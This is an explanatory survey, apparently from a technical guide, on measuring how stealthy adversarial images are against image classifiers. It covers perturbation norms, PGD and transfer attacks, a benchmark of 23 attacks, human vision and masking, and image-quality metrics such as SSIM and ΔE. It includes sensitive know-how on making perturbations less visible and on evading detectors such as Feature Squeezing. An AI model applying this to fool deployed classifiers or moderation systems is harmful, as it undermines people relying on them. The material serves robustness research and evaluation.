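# How to judge the stealthiness of adversarial images

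## What it means for an adversarial image to be stealthy

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, mislabels it, while a person still sees the same content. For example, a person looking at an altered photograph of a panda still sees a panda, but the classifier outputs some other label. The alteration is often very small. Szegedy and colleagues first reported the effect, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) recount in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*.

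Papers that propose a new way of making adversarial images usually describe the alteration as imperceptible, by which they mostly mean that it stays under a numerical cap. An alteration under the cap may still be visible, and few attack papers check whether people can see it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) implemented 20 published attacks for *Hide and Seek*, a study of how noticeable attack images are, and knew of very few attack papers that had shown their images to human evaluators.

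The stealthiness of an adversarial image is how well it evades a given observer, whether that is a person, a detection program or an investigator. One part of stealthiness is imperceptibility, which is how hard it is for a person to see the alteration.

Researchers disagree about whether an adversarial image has to be imperceptible. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) contrasts Szegedy's "imperceptible" changes with later work in which the attacker pastes a plainly visible patch onto the picture. Elsayed and colleagues, who made images that mislead people under time pressure, pointed out that if adversarial images had to be imperceptible by definition, nobody could make one that fools a human. It is easiest to use "adversarial" for an image's effect on the classifier and "stealthy" for changes that a particular observer fails to notice.

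### Images, classifiers and perturbations

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of whole numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, therefore has 150,528 numbers.

The classifier computes a score for each category from this list. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and outputs the most probable category. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 categories.

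The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the adversarial image and the original. If a pixel's value is 120 in the original and 124 in the adversarial image, the perturbation at that pixel is +4.

### Measuring the size of a perturbation

To cap a perturbation, one needs a single number for its size, and mathematicians have several on offer, called norms. Take a greyscale image of just four pixels with the values (120, 200, 64, 30), and three ways of altering it:

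| Perturbation | Altered image | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+5, 0, 0, 0) | (125, 200, 64, 30) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (+4, 0, −3, 0) | (124, 200, 61, 30) | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| (+1, −2, +2, −4) | (121, 198, 66, 26) | 4 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

L0 is the number of pixels that changed. L1 is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For the middle row, this is √(16 + 9) = 5. L∞ (read "L-infinity") is the largest single change, ignoring its sign. L1 and L2 are cases of one formula, (|v₁|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p set to 1 or 2, and L∞ is the formula's limit as p goes to infinity.

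The choice of norm matters even at this scale. An L∞ cap of 4 rules out the top row, which changes one pixel, but allows the bottom row, which changes all of them. An L2 cap of 5 allows all three rows.

Most work on transfer attacks, the main subject of stealthiness comparisons, caps the L∞ norm at a value called ε. With ε = 16, no colour value may change by more than 16 levels out of 255. Nobody seems to have considered this a faithful model of eyesight. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric measures human perceptual similarity perfectly and declined to say which one is best. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the L∞ norm as a stand-in for perceptual similarity and left more comprehensive notions to future research. Their paper, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, did much to make the L∞ cap standard.

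A reviewer should also check how a paper calculates its norms, because raw figures can't be compared across papers that use different, though valid, conventions. Carlini and Wagner scale pixel values from 0 to 1, so a cap of 16 levels becomes 16/255, or about 0.063. For colour images, they count a pixel once under L0 if any of its three values changed; another author might count the values separately. Liu and colleagues divide every norm by the size of the image, so attacks with a cap of 8 levels appear in their tables with an L∞ of 0.003.

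### Projected gradient descent

The standard method for finding a perturbation under such a cap is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a measure of how well the classifier is doing on the image, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The loss is near zero when the classifier is confidently right and grows as that probability falls. PGD looks for a permitted perturbation that makes the loss large, by repeating four operations:

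1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This yields one number per colour value: its sign gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and its magnitude gives how steeply.
2. Keep the sign and throw away the magnitude, which leaves +1 or −1 for nearly every value.
3. Move every value by a small fixed step in that direction.
4. Clip. Wherever a value has drifted further than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit, and keep everything between 0 and 255.

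In symbols, the next image is Π(x + α · sign(g)), where x is the current image, g the gradient at x, α the step size and Π the clipping.

In the four-pixel example, suppose ε is 4, the step is 3, and the signs in the first round are (+, −, +, −). The image goes from (120, 200, 64, 30) to (123, 197, 67, 27), and every pixel is still within 4 of its original value. If the signs in the second round are (+, −, −, −), the step leads to (126, 194, 64, 24). The first, second and fourth pixels are now 6 away from their original values, so clipping brings them back to 4 away and gives (124, 196, 64, 26). The third pixel is back at its original value. After some tens of rounds, most pixels tend to be at or near the maximum change of ε.

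Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point within the cap. On two sets of small images, they restarted it 100,000 times for each of several examples, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which is much of the reason PGD became the baseline. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the largest comparison of stealthiness among transfer attacks so far, defines PGD as starting from the original image. Because "PGD" covers both variants, careful testers report which one they ran.

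The sign operation affects visibility because it moves pixels that hardly affect the classifier by the same step as pixels that affect it a great deal. The change therefore spreads over the whole picture, including empty sky. Carlini and Wagner's attack, by contrast, has no fixed cap. It minimises the size of the perturbation together with a term that rewards the wrong label. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) explain in *Feature Squeezing* that it uses a binary search to find the best balance between the two. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, PGD with a cap of 8 altered 97% of the image and moved the values by 5.3 levels on average, while the L2 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack altered 65% and moved them by about 1.2.

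### White-box and transfer attacks

PGD needs the gradient, and computing it requires full access to the classifier, including its internal parameters. Researchers call this the white-box setting. It suits a developer who wants to know the worst that could happen to a model. An outsider attacking a commercial service rarely has that access.

One way round the problem is to send the service many slightly different images and learn from its answers, but a stream of odd queries may expose the attacker. A transfer attack avoids these queries. The attacker uses white-box access to a freely available model, called the surrogate, to compute the adversarial image, then submits it to the target model. This often works because an image that fools one network tends to fool others that do the same task. The success rate should be the share of images that the *target* mislabels, because the surrogate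 is easier to fool.

Stealthiness is more of a problem for transfer attacks than for white-box attacks. A tiny perturbation is often enough in the white-box setting, but Zhao and colleagues note that transfer attacks normally need larger ones. A simple norm is a poor guide to how an image looks once perturbations are no longer very small, and a cap of 16 is large enough for this to apply.

### Choosing the observer

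Before measuring stealthiness, an evaluator has to decide whom the image should fool besides the classifier. Four kinds of observer cover most cases, and an image that fools one may be obvious to another.

A person who has the original beside the altered image only has to spot a difference, as when a dataset's owner checks a returned copy for tampering. A person who sees only the altered image has to judge whether it looks natural. Liu and colleagues tested both situations, and a third in which people could look at other, clean images from the same dataset. Their clearest case is a colour filter of the kind Instagram offers. With the original alongside, participants noticed the filter 98.6% of the time. Without it, they flagged 33% to 39% of the filtered images, but they also flagged 12% to 24% of the untouched ones, so part of the higher figure reflects general suspicion. The filter served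 as a backdoor trigger, a pattern that an attacker teaches to a model during training, so these were not adversarial images in the strict sense. The result still shows that an obvious change can look natural to someone who doesn't have the original.

A program can detect an adversarial image even when the change is invisible to people. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner got Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, to mislabel pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, or one level out of 255. No person will see that change, even with the original for comparison. *Feature Squeezing* describes a detector that runs the classifier on both the image as it arrived and a copy with fewer colour levels, then raises an alarm if the outputs disagree. Reducing the colour levels barely affects the output for a clean photograph, but the rounding can easily remove a one-level change.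 If it removes enough of the change, the classifier labels the copy correctly, and the disagreement with the first output triggers the alarm.

An investigator who already suspects an image may want to know which attack produced it, and an attack that is easier to notice can be harder to identify. Zhao and colleagues tested an attack called PI whose images score worse than PGD's on all five of their image-quality measures. Yet when they trained a program to name the attack behind each image, its accuracy on PI was low, apparently because two closely related attacks leave similar patterns. Someone comparing PI's images with the originals has a good chance of noticing a change, but the investigator may still be unable to tell which of the three attacks was responsible.

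There is an argument that human observers don't matter, so an attacker has little reason to make an adversarial image imperceptible. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, observes that nobody can check every input to a system that runs at scale. If a service verifies millions of faces automatically, having a person check each one would defeat the purpose, and an attacker can always wait until no one is watching.

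This seems right, and it is a good reason not to define a successful attack as one that is invisible to humans. But stealthiness can still matter. An unattended system may have an automated filter in front of it, and someone may check the logs after an incident. In other settings, people do look at the images, as when moderators review reported pictures or curators inspect training data. The realistic observer depends on the deployment, so a claim of stealthiness can't really be tested unless it specifies one.

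### The benchmark of transfer attacks

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues compared 23 transfer attacks, published between 2018 and 2023, with PGD as the baseline. The revised version, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, volume 48, issue 1, pages 765–780. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a later paper on the same subject, lists the work under 2025 with a different subtitle.

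The test set is 5,000 ImageNet photographs, roughly five per category. The main results use ResNet-50, a common image classifier, as the surrogate and cap perturbations at an L∞ norm of 16/255, with a second run at 8/255. The targets include three other convolutional networks (DenseNet-121, VGG-19 and Inception-v3) and one vision transformer, which has a quite different design. Any wrong label counts as a success. Before any attack, all four convolutional networks label every photograph correctly, but the transformer gets 5.3% wrong, so success rates against it don't start from zero. The study also tests the attacks against 11 defences, including the commercial Google Cloud Vision service, and examines stealthiness through image-quality metrics, a user study and attempts to trace images back to their attacks.

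They sort the attacks into five families. The attacks in four of these follow PGD's loop and alter one component of it.

Gradient stabilization methods (MI, NI, PI) base each update on a running total of earlier gradients as well as the current one. This keeps the search from settling on a perturbation that works only on the surrogate model.

Input augmentation changes the image used to compute the gradient. DI randomly resizes and pads the image, TI shifts it, SI rescales its pixel values, VT adds noise, and Admix blends in an image from another category. A perturbation that still works after these changes depends less on the details of one model.

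Feature disruption attacks (TAP, AA, ILA, FIA, NAA) change the loss to target the network's intermediate layers, which represent the image as features such as textures and parts. They target these layers because different networks have more in common there than in their final outputs. Most of these attacks push the adversarial image's features as far as possible from the original's.

Surrogate refinement (SGM, LinBP, RFA, IAA, DSM) changes the model the attacker uses to compute the gradient, usually so that the model's output varies more smoothly with its input. RFA, for instance, uses a surrogate whose training included adversarial images.

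In generative modeling (GAP, CDA, GAPF, BIA, TTP), the attacker trains a second network, the generator, to produce perturbations that fool a fixed classifier. Once trained, the generator produces a perturbation for any new image in a single pass, without an iterative loop. Clipping then keeps the perturbation within the attacker's chosen limit.

The comparison by Zhao and colleagues is more careful than most. They ran each attack with its core technique only, gave similar attacks the same settings, and ran the iterative ones for 50 rounds, except for gradient stabilization, which they stopped at 10 because its success on target models can fall after that. But the surrogate models differed, a detail listed only in an appendix table. Four of the five generative attacks trained their generators against ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, and only TTP used ResNet-50. The different surrogate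 could therefore explain some of any gap in success or visibility between the generative family and the others. The selection of attacks also stops at 2023. Zhao and colleagues expect future attacks to fall into the same five families unless someone comes up with a completely new design. That is plausible, but a reviewer can't tell how visible a new attack's images are from its family alone.

This section covers only images. Carlini and Wagner note that each domain needs its own distance metric, so text, audio and tabular data need their own definitions of imperceptibility. For a loan application, for example, Ballet and colleagues weight each change by how likely an expert is to check that entry, so a false income counts as far more perceptible than a false number of pets.

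## What a norm bound limits and what it leaves free

An L∞ cap of 16 limits how far each colour value can change, but not how many values change by that much. *Feature Squeezing* points out that an attack under such a cap can alter every pixel by the full amount. One attack might change a few thousand values by 16 and barely alter the rest, while another changes all 150,528 values by 16. Both attackers can truthfully report ε = 16. A measure of the average change would distinguish the two attacks, but perturbations with the same average can still look very different.

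### Average change

The usual measure starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes over all N colour values. Its square root is the root-mean-square change (RMS), which is in ordinary pixel levels and so is easier to read. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the RMS on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

PSNR = 20 · log10(255 / RMS)

A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and halving the RMS adds about 6 dB. Small differences in decibels are therefore easy to underrate. A drop from 28 to 25 dB means the RMS has grown by about 40%.

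For an image of a given size, MSE, RMS and PSNR carry the same information as the L2 norm, which equals the RMS times √N. The three perturbations in the four-pixel table each have an L2 norm of 5, so they share an MSE of 6.25, an RMS of 2.5 and a PSNR of 40.2 dB, even though one changes a single pixel and another changes all four.

Under a cap of ε, the RMS change can't exceed ε, and it reaches ε only if every value changes by the maximum. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which introduced the MI attack, states the same limit as an L2 norm of ε√N, where N is the number of values. The PSNR is therefore at least 24.05 dB for any attack with ε = 16, and at least 30.07 dB with ε = 8.

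Solving the formula for RMS gives RMS = 255 / 10^(PSNR/20), so a reader can calculate the average change from a published PSNR. Dividing that change by ε gives the share of the budget that the attack used. The table does this for some of the PSNR values that Zhao and colleagues report.

| Attack | PSNR at ε = 16 | RMS | Share of ε | PSNR at ε = 8 | RMS | Share of ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
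| PGD | 28.11 | 10.0 | 63% | 33.65 | 5.3 | 66% |
| DI | 27.99 | 10.2 | 64% | 33.42 | 5.4 | 68% |
| NI | 26.03 | 12.7 | 80% | 31.97 | 6.4 | 80% |
| MI | 24.85 | 14.6 | 91% | 32.13 | 6.3 | 79% |
| TTP | 25.81 | 13.1 | 82% | 30.93 | 7.2 | 91% |
| GAP | 25.18 | 14.0 | 88% | 30.17 | 7.9 | 99% |
| CDA | 24.20 | 15.7 | 98% | 30.46 | 7.7 | 96% |
| Largest possible change | 24.05 | 16.0 | 100% | 30.07 | 8.0 | 100% |

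At the same ε of 16, CDA changes the image by over 50% more than PGD does, on average. Any comparison that reports only ε does not show this difference.

One can test the method on an attack whose budget use is known in advance. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step predecessor of PGD, moves every value by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, so its PSNR should be almost exactly at the floor. Liu and colleagues ran it at ε = 8 and report a PSNR of 30.42 dB, against a floor of 30.07. That is an RMS of 7.7, or 96% of the budget. The missing 4% presumably comes from pixels that were already close to black or white and could not change by the full ε, plus the roughly 1% of values that didn't change.

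The conversion is approximate because the published figures are averages over many images. The average of a logarithm isn't the logarithm of the average, so the recovered RMS comes out somewhat low. The error is tiny for attacks with a fixed cap. Liu and colleagues also report FGSM's MSE directly, as 59.2, and its square root is again 7.7. The conversion is unreliable for attacks without a cap, such as DeepFool, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works on each image. DeepFool's mean PSNR in their tests is 40.98 dB, which converts to an RMS of 2.3, but its reported MSE of 24.55 gives 5.0. DeepFool needs much larger changes for some images than for others, and the mean PSNR mostly reflects the images that need small changes.

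Definitions can also differ. Zhao and colleagues use the image's own maximum value in the formula instead of the 255 used above. This should matter little for most photographs, which contain something nearly white, but the converted RMS would be too high for a set of dark images.

### Why attacks use different shares of the budget

Suppose an attack takes ten steps, each of size ε/10. If the gradient at a pixel has the same sign in every step, the pixel ends exactly ε from its original value. If the signs are random, most of the steps cancel out, and the root-mean-square (RMS) change is √10 times one step, or about 0.32ε. An attack's RMS therefore depends heavily on how often the signs flip between steps.

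The number and size of the steps also matter. If the steps are large or numerous enough that pixels keep hitting the cap, even random signs will eventually spread the changes evenly between −ε and +ε, which gives an RMS of ε/√3, or 0.58ε. PGD's 63% is not far above that. Zhao and colleagues don't list PGD's step size, so readers can't work out how much of the 63% comes from consistent gradients.

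In this benchmark, PGD can't have changed most values by the full limit of 16. An RMS change of 10 means a mean square of 100, and a change of 16 has a square of 256. So at most 100/256, or 39%, of the values can have changed by 16, and only if the others didn't change at all.

Momentum, the running total that MI keeps, reduces the flipping. Suppose the gradients at one pixel over five rounds are +3, +2, −1, +1 and −2. PGD uses the signs +, +, −, +, −, so the pixel ends one step from where it started. MI's running totals are 3, 5, 4, 5 and 3, all positive, so the pixel moves five steps in the same direction. (MI normally rescales each gradient before adding it, but the principle is the same.) In the benchmark, past gradients keep their full weight in the total, so early rounds influence the sign until the end.

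The table's figure of 91% for MI at ε = 16 may overstate how much of the budget momentum attacks use. NI, which also uses momentum, comes to 80% at both caps, PI is within a point of that, and MI itself comes to only 79% at ε = 8. Zhao and colleagues don't comment on the discrepancy. In Liu and colleagues' tests at ε = 8, the momentum attack had an MSE of 45.09, which corresponds to 84% of the budget, compared with 35.07 and 74% for PGD. About 80% seems a safer estimate for momentum than 91%. The share also depends on the implementation, since PGD used 66% in one study and 74% in the other. PGD's random start doesn't seem to explain the higher figure, because Liu and colleagues got a similar MSE of 34.96 with the basic iterative method, which has no random start.

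Generative attacks use most of the budget for a different reason. The generator's output has no limit until the attacker clips it. If a generator's changes are spread evenly between −50 and +50, clipping at a cap of 16 turns 68% of them into exactly +16 or −16, and the RMS is 14.2, or 89% of the budget. At a cap of 8, clipping affects 84% of the changes, and the RMS rises to 95% of the budget. If this account is right, generative attacks should use a larger share of a tighter budget. GAP and TTP clearly do, and so do GAPF and BIA. CDA is the exception, but it is so near the maximum at both caps that its share has little room to rise.

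This affects what a success rate at a fixed ε means. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (2021) argues that attacks with the same ε differ in strength, because those with larger L2 distances transfer better. It reports that some PGD variants have L2 distances 70% above the baseline, with more visible perturbations. The baseline must therefore have used less than 59% of its budget, since no variant can exceed 100%. The paper also claims that almost all attacks transfer about equally well when their L2 distances are equal. DI doesn't fit this claim well. Its RMS in the benchmark is within 2% of PGD's, yet it fools DenseNet-121 on 99.0% of images, compared with 79.6% for PGD. Budget use gives some attacks an unfair advantage, but it can't fully explain why they transfer.

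One remedy is to cap the L2 norm, which limits the RMS directly. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* includes such a test, with a cap of 16√N. This is looser than an L∞ cap of 16, because it permits the same maximum RMS but lets single values change by more than 16 if others change by less. Momentum still helped in that test. In one set of results, the iterative attack fooled a held-out model 89.7% of the time with momentum and 65.3% without it. But two attacks under the same cap can produce different RMS values, so a careful comparison reports the RMS for each attack.

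### The same RMS in four patterns

Matching the RMS still leaves the attacker free to choose where the changes go. Consider four ways to alter a photograph, ignoring any pixels too close to black or white to move:

- add 16 to every value;
- add 16 and subtract 16 on alternate pixels, like a fine checkerboard;
- add random noise of +16 or −16 to a picture of clear sky;
- add exactly the same noise to a close-up of an animal's fur.

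Consider three perturbations that change every pixel value by 16 on a 0–255 scale. The first brightens every pixel, the second alternates between brightening and darkening in a checkerboard, and the third chooses between them at random. All three have an L∞ norm of 16, an RMS of 16 and a PSNR of 24.05 dB, but they look different. The first looks like a slightly longer exposure, and someone without the original would have no reason to suspect it. The checkerboard may appear as a faint texture, or be invisible from further away. The random noise is obvious in smooth areas such as sky and much harder to see in textured areas such as fur.

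Vision science explains most of these differences with two ideas, contrast sensitivity and masking. People are poor at judging the absolute brightness of a point. Borji notes that the visual system works by relative difference and contrast, and that evolution never required it to measure exact intensities. The contrast of a pattern is the difference between its lightest and darkest parts, divided by their sum. Adding 16 to every pixel value creates no new pattern, so the visual system has little to detect.

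Contrast also depends on the background, because a screen's light output rises faster than the pixel value. With the norm fixed at 16, alternating +16 and −16 on a typical display produces a contrast of about 0.27 around a mid-grey value of 128 and about 0.73 around a dark value of 40.

The lowest contrast that a person can see depends on how fine the pattern is. Researchers measure fineness in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark repetitions in one degree of the visual field (about a centimetre on a screen 60 cm away). Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the lowest visible contrast. For brightness patterns, it peaks at a few cycles per degree, where a contrast of about half a percent can be visible. It is lower for broad, gradual variations and falls steeply for very fine ones, until people see only uniform grey at around 50 or 60 cycles per degree. Sensitivity to colour variations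 disappears at far fewer cycles per degree, so a fine pattern that raises red while lowering green can be less visible than one with the same norm that raises and lowers both together.

On an ordinary monitor, a checkerboard that alternates every pixel has a spatial frequency of roughly 20 to 30 cycles per degree, well above the frequency at which the eye is most sensitive. Enlarging the image fourfold lowers this to between 5 and 8 cycles per degree, where the eye is far more sensitive. The visibility of a perturbation therefore depends on viewing distance and zoom level, neither of which appears in any norm. Liu and colleagues, for example, enlarged their smallest images fourfold before showing them to participants, which also made any noise in them coarser.

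Masking explains the difference between sky and fur. A strong pattern makes it harder to see a weaker one in the same place, especially if the two have similar fineness and orientation. Fur has a lot of fine, irregular contrast that hides the noise, while the sky has almost none. Liu and colleagues' participants also found noise-based attacks harder to notice in complex ImageNet photographs, while almost any alteration stood out on synthetic digits with a clean background. But the photographs were also larger and sharper than the digits, so masking may not explain the whole difference.

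### Hiding changes where they show least

Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth adversarial examples*, based an attack on this principle. They borrowed the idea from digital watermarking, where textured areas and contours can hide a strong signal but flat areas can't. Their method links each pixel to its neighbours and gives a link more weight when the two pixels have similar colours. The perturbation must vary little across heavily weighted links, so it has to be smooth on a flat background but may jump as sharply as the image does across an edge, where the weights are low.

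They added this constraint to Carlini and Wagner's attack and compared the two versions with white-box access to Inception v3. Both succeeded on 99% of images, but the constraint lowered the average L2 distance from 4.91 to 3.00, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. At Inception v3's usual input size, these distances correspond to RMS changes of roughly 2.4 and 1.5 levels out of 255, far smaller than those in the transfer benchmark.

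On some photographs, the smooth version had the larger L2 distance but still scored as less visible on MAD ("most apparent distortion"), an image-quality metric that compares an altered picture with its original. A larger norm can therefore go with a less visible change, at least as measured by MAD. Across the ImageNet test set, 93% of the smooth images had the better MAD score. Zhang and colleagues chose MAD because an earlier study had found that, of 15 metrics, it came closest to viewers' judgments, but they didn't run a user study themselves.

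A smooth perturbation can still be visible. Zhang and colleagues also tried a crude variant that smooths the gradient at each round of a PGD-style attack. The smoothed gradient was often a poor direction for fooling the classifier, so the attack had to make larger changes. On images of handwritten digits, the average L2 distance roughly doubled, from 1.71 to 3.36. The perturbations were smoother than ordinary PGD noise but plainly visible on some photographs.

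Masking also depends on the observer viewing the image without processing it. Zhang and colleagues describe a simple method that subtracts the local average from each pixel, then divides by a measure of the variation around it. This amplifies faint patterns in flat areas and needs only the altered image. It makes the noise from several popular attacks easy to see, while the smooth perturbation from their own attack stays hidden. Anyone who claims that an image would pass a determined inspector should test it with a similar method.

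### Large norms that are hard to see

A norm can also be large when the change is hard to see. Suppose the left half of a 224 by 224 image is black, the right half is white, and the boundary moves one pixel to the right. Few people would notice, but one column of pixels has gone from 255 to 0, so the L∞ norm is 255, almost 16 times the usual cap of 16. The RMS is 17 and the PSNR is 23.5 dB. By both RMS and PSNR, the shift is worse than any perturbation that cap allows, including heavy noise over the whole picture.

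Borji makes this argument with a single handwritten digit. Slightly rotating or shifting it is almost impossible to notice but produces a large distance under the norms. He adds that erasing an important edge can change what a person sees while adding little distance, since the norms, unlike people, treat all pixels alike.

His example is only an illustration, but Liu and colleagues measured a similar case. Their WaNet backdoor trigger warps the image slightly. Its average MSE was 45.86, nearly the same as the 45.09 of the momentum attack at ε = 8, but its largest single changes were several times bigger than that attack's. Even with the original alongside, participants noticed the warp only 28.5% of the time, compared with an average of 62% for the noise-based adversarial attacks. An L∞ cap of 8 would exclude WaNet even though participants noticed it less often.

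### Would a different norm do better?

L∞ is a convention, so one could look for a value of p in the general norm formula that matches human vision more closely. With p = 1, one change of 10 levels adds as much to the sum as ten changes of 1 level. With p = 1.5 it adds about three times as much, and with p = 2 ten times as much. Raising p therefore penalises a few large changes more heavily relative to many small ones.

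Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested values of p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05. They attacked nine classifiers (five convolutional networks and four transformers) on four image datasets, with white-box access throughout. For each combination of classifier, dataset and p, they set ε at the point where the classifier's accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. This equal-success comparison holds the effect on the classifier constant, which is a better design than fixing ε because the same ε means something different at every p.

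They then scored the perturbations for sparsity and smoothness, two properties thought to make changes hard to see. A perturbation is sparse if a few values hold most of the change. One of their two sparsity measures, the Hoyer measure, is (√N − L1/L2) / (√N − 1). In the four-pixel table, it is 1 for the perturbation that changes one pixel, 0.6 for the one that changes two, and 0.2 for the one that changes all four. A perturbation is smooth if neighbouring changes are similar. Two of the three smoothness measures blur or filter the perturbation and measure how much it changes, since blurring barely changes a smooth pattern. The third measures how well the slope of the surrounding pattern predicts each value.

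Smoothness increased with p and levelled off at about 1.4. Sparsity peaked at around 1.3 and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. To combine the measures, Eilers and colleagues rescaled each to run from 0 to 1 and looked for the p that maximized the lowest of the five scores. The best values were mostly between 1.3 and 1.5. Those for convolutional networks clustered around 1.3, while those for transformers varied more and tended to be higher. For one transformer, the best p moved from 1.3 to 1.7 after training on adversarial images.

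The peak in sparsity at p = 1.3 is a little suspect because the study used one attack algorithm at p = 1 and another at every higher value. Both kinds of score shifted abruptly at the switch, and Eilers and colleagues attribute the peak mainly to the change of algorithm. Part of the apparent weakness of p = 1 may therefore be due to the algorithm used there.

A bigger problem is that the study had no human participants, so it didn't test whether these scores match what people notice. Rescaling the measures also assumes that sparsity and smoothness matter equally, and counterexamples are easy to find. A uniform brightness shift is perfectly smooth and has a Hoyer score of 0, yet it is the hardest of the four patterns above to notice. Changing a single pixel drastically is as sparse as a perturbation can be, but Zhang and colleagues call it arguably one of the most visible attacks.

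The measures also depend only on the perturbation, not on the image it is added to. The same noise gets the same score on sky and on fur, so choosing p by these measures can't account for masking. A p between 1.3 and 1.5 is a reasonable compromise for someone who wants perturbations that are both sparse and smooth. The study didn't test any p above 2, so its results offer no guidance on the L∞ caps of 8 and 16 that transfer attacks use.

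## Choosing and computing image-quality metrics

A norm gives the same noise the same size on sky and on fur. Image-quality metrics depend on the picture as well as the perturbation, so some of them can tell the two cases apart. A full-reference metric compares the altered image with the original, while a no-reference metric scores the altered image alone. The metric should have the same information as the observer in the claim:

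| Metric | What it compares | Range | Observer it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images | −1 to 1; 1 means identical | A person with the original alongside |
| ΔE | Colour, pixel by pixel, in two images | 0 upwards; 0 means identical | The same person, especially for colour shifts |
| LPIPS | A neural network's features for two images | 0 upwards; 0 means no difference in features | The same person |
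| FID | A neural network's features for two sets of images | 0 upwards; 0 means matching statistics | A curator comparing a whole batch with a clean collection |
| NIQE | One image with the statistics of good photographs | 0 upwards; lower is better | A person who sees only the altered image |

None of these metrics can replace a detection program, which may catch changes that no person can see. A claim about a detector should be tested with that detector.

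### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) scores small windows of the two images and averages the results. The usual window is 11 by 11 pixels, with more weight near the centre. Each window needs five numbers: the mean pixel value in each image (μx and μy), the two standard deviations (σx and σy), and the covariance σxy, which is high when both images get lighter and darker in the same places. These give three scores:

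- luminance = (2μxμy + C1) / (μx² + μy² + C1)
- contrast = (2σxσy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2)
- structure = (σxy + C2/2) / (σxσy + C2/2)

The window's SSIM is the product of the three. The constants stop the fractions from becoming unstable when a window is almost black or almost flat. For pixel values from 0 to 255 they are normally C1 = (0.01 × 255)² = 6.5025 and C2 = (0.03 × 255)² = 58.5225. Contrast times structure simplifies to (2σxy + C2) / (σx² + σy² + C2), so most code computes only two factors. (The formula in the appendix by Zhao and colleagues has a misprint: it adds the two factors of the numerator instead of multiplying them.)

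If every pixel in a grey patch with a mean of 128 changes by 16, the PSNR is 24.05 dB, whether each pixel gets lighter or darker. Brightening them all raises the mean to 144 without changing the pattern, so the contrast and structure terms of SSIM stay at 1, and the luminance term is (2 × 128 × 144 + 6.5) / (128² + 144² + 6.5) = 0.993.

Random noise of ±16 leaves the mean unchanged but adds 16² = 256 to the variance. On a nearly flat patch with a standard deviation of 2, the variance rises from 4 to 260. The covariance stays at 4 because the noise is unrelated to the patch, so SSIM is (8 + 58.5) / (4 + 260 + 58.5) = 0.21. On a textured patch with a standard deviation of 50, the same noise raises the variance from 2,500 to 2,756, and SSIM is (5,000 + 58.5) / (2,500 + 2,756 + 58.5) = 0.95.

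| Perturbation | PSNR | SSIM | Mean ΔE |
|---|---|---|---|
| +16 everywhere, nearly flat patch | 24.05 dB | 0.993 | 5.7 |
| ±16 noise, nearly flat patch | 24.05 dB | 0.21 | 6.0 |
| ±16 noise, textured patch | 24.05 dB | 0.95 | 5.0 |

SSIM ranks these in the order that masking and contrast sensitivity predict, which PSNR can't do. Its components can also explain a surprising score. On the flat patch, contrast is 0.38 and structure is 0.54, so the noise damaged both. Zhao and colleagues used the components this way to work out why RFA, an attack with smooth perturbations, had a better SSIM than PGD.

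Many implementations of SSIM convert the images to grey first, which hides changes of colour. SSIM also penalises small movements far too heavily. If neighbouring pixels in a patch of fur have a correlation of 0.5 and the attacker shifts the fur sideways by one pixel, the covariance drops to half the variance and SSIM falls to about 0.51. Almost nobody would see the shift, but it scores far worse than the ±16 noise on the same fur. A variant called CW-SSIM uses wavelets to reduce this sensitivity.

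Averaging over windows can also hide noise confined to a small area. If a noisy sky scoring 0.21 covers a tenth of a photograph and textured ground scoring 0.95 covers the rest, the image scores 0.88. Viewers may look only at the sky, so a map of the window scores is worth keeping.

The constants are also easy to get wrong because they must match the pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 but the code uses constants meant for 0 to 255, the constants outweigh the other terms in the formula, and the noisy flat patch scores 0.9999 instead of 0.21. A paper that reports an SSIM near 1 for every attack may have made this mistake.

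### ΔE

ΔE is a distance between two colours. The current version, CIEDE2000, first converts each pixel to lightness (L), chroma (C, the strength of the colour) and hue (H). It then combines the three differences:

ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R · (ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H)]

The S terms depend on the colours and shrink differences that people find harder to see, such as a small change in an already vivid colour. R is a correction that matters mostly for blues. The full formula has three more constants, normally set to 1. As a rule of thumb, a ΔE of about 1 is just visible between two large, uniform patches side by side. To score an image, Zhao and colleagues average ΔE over all pixels.

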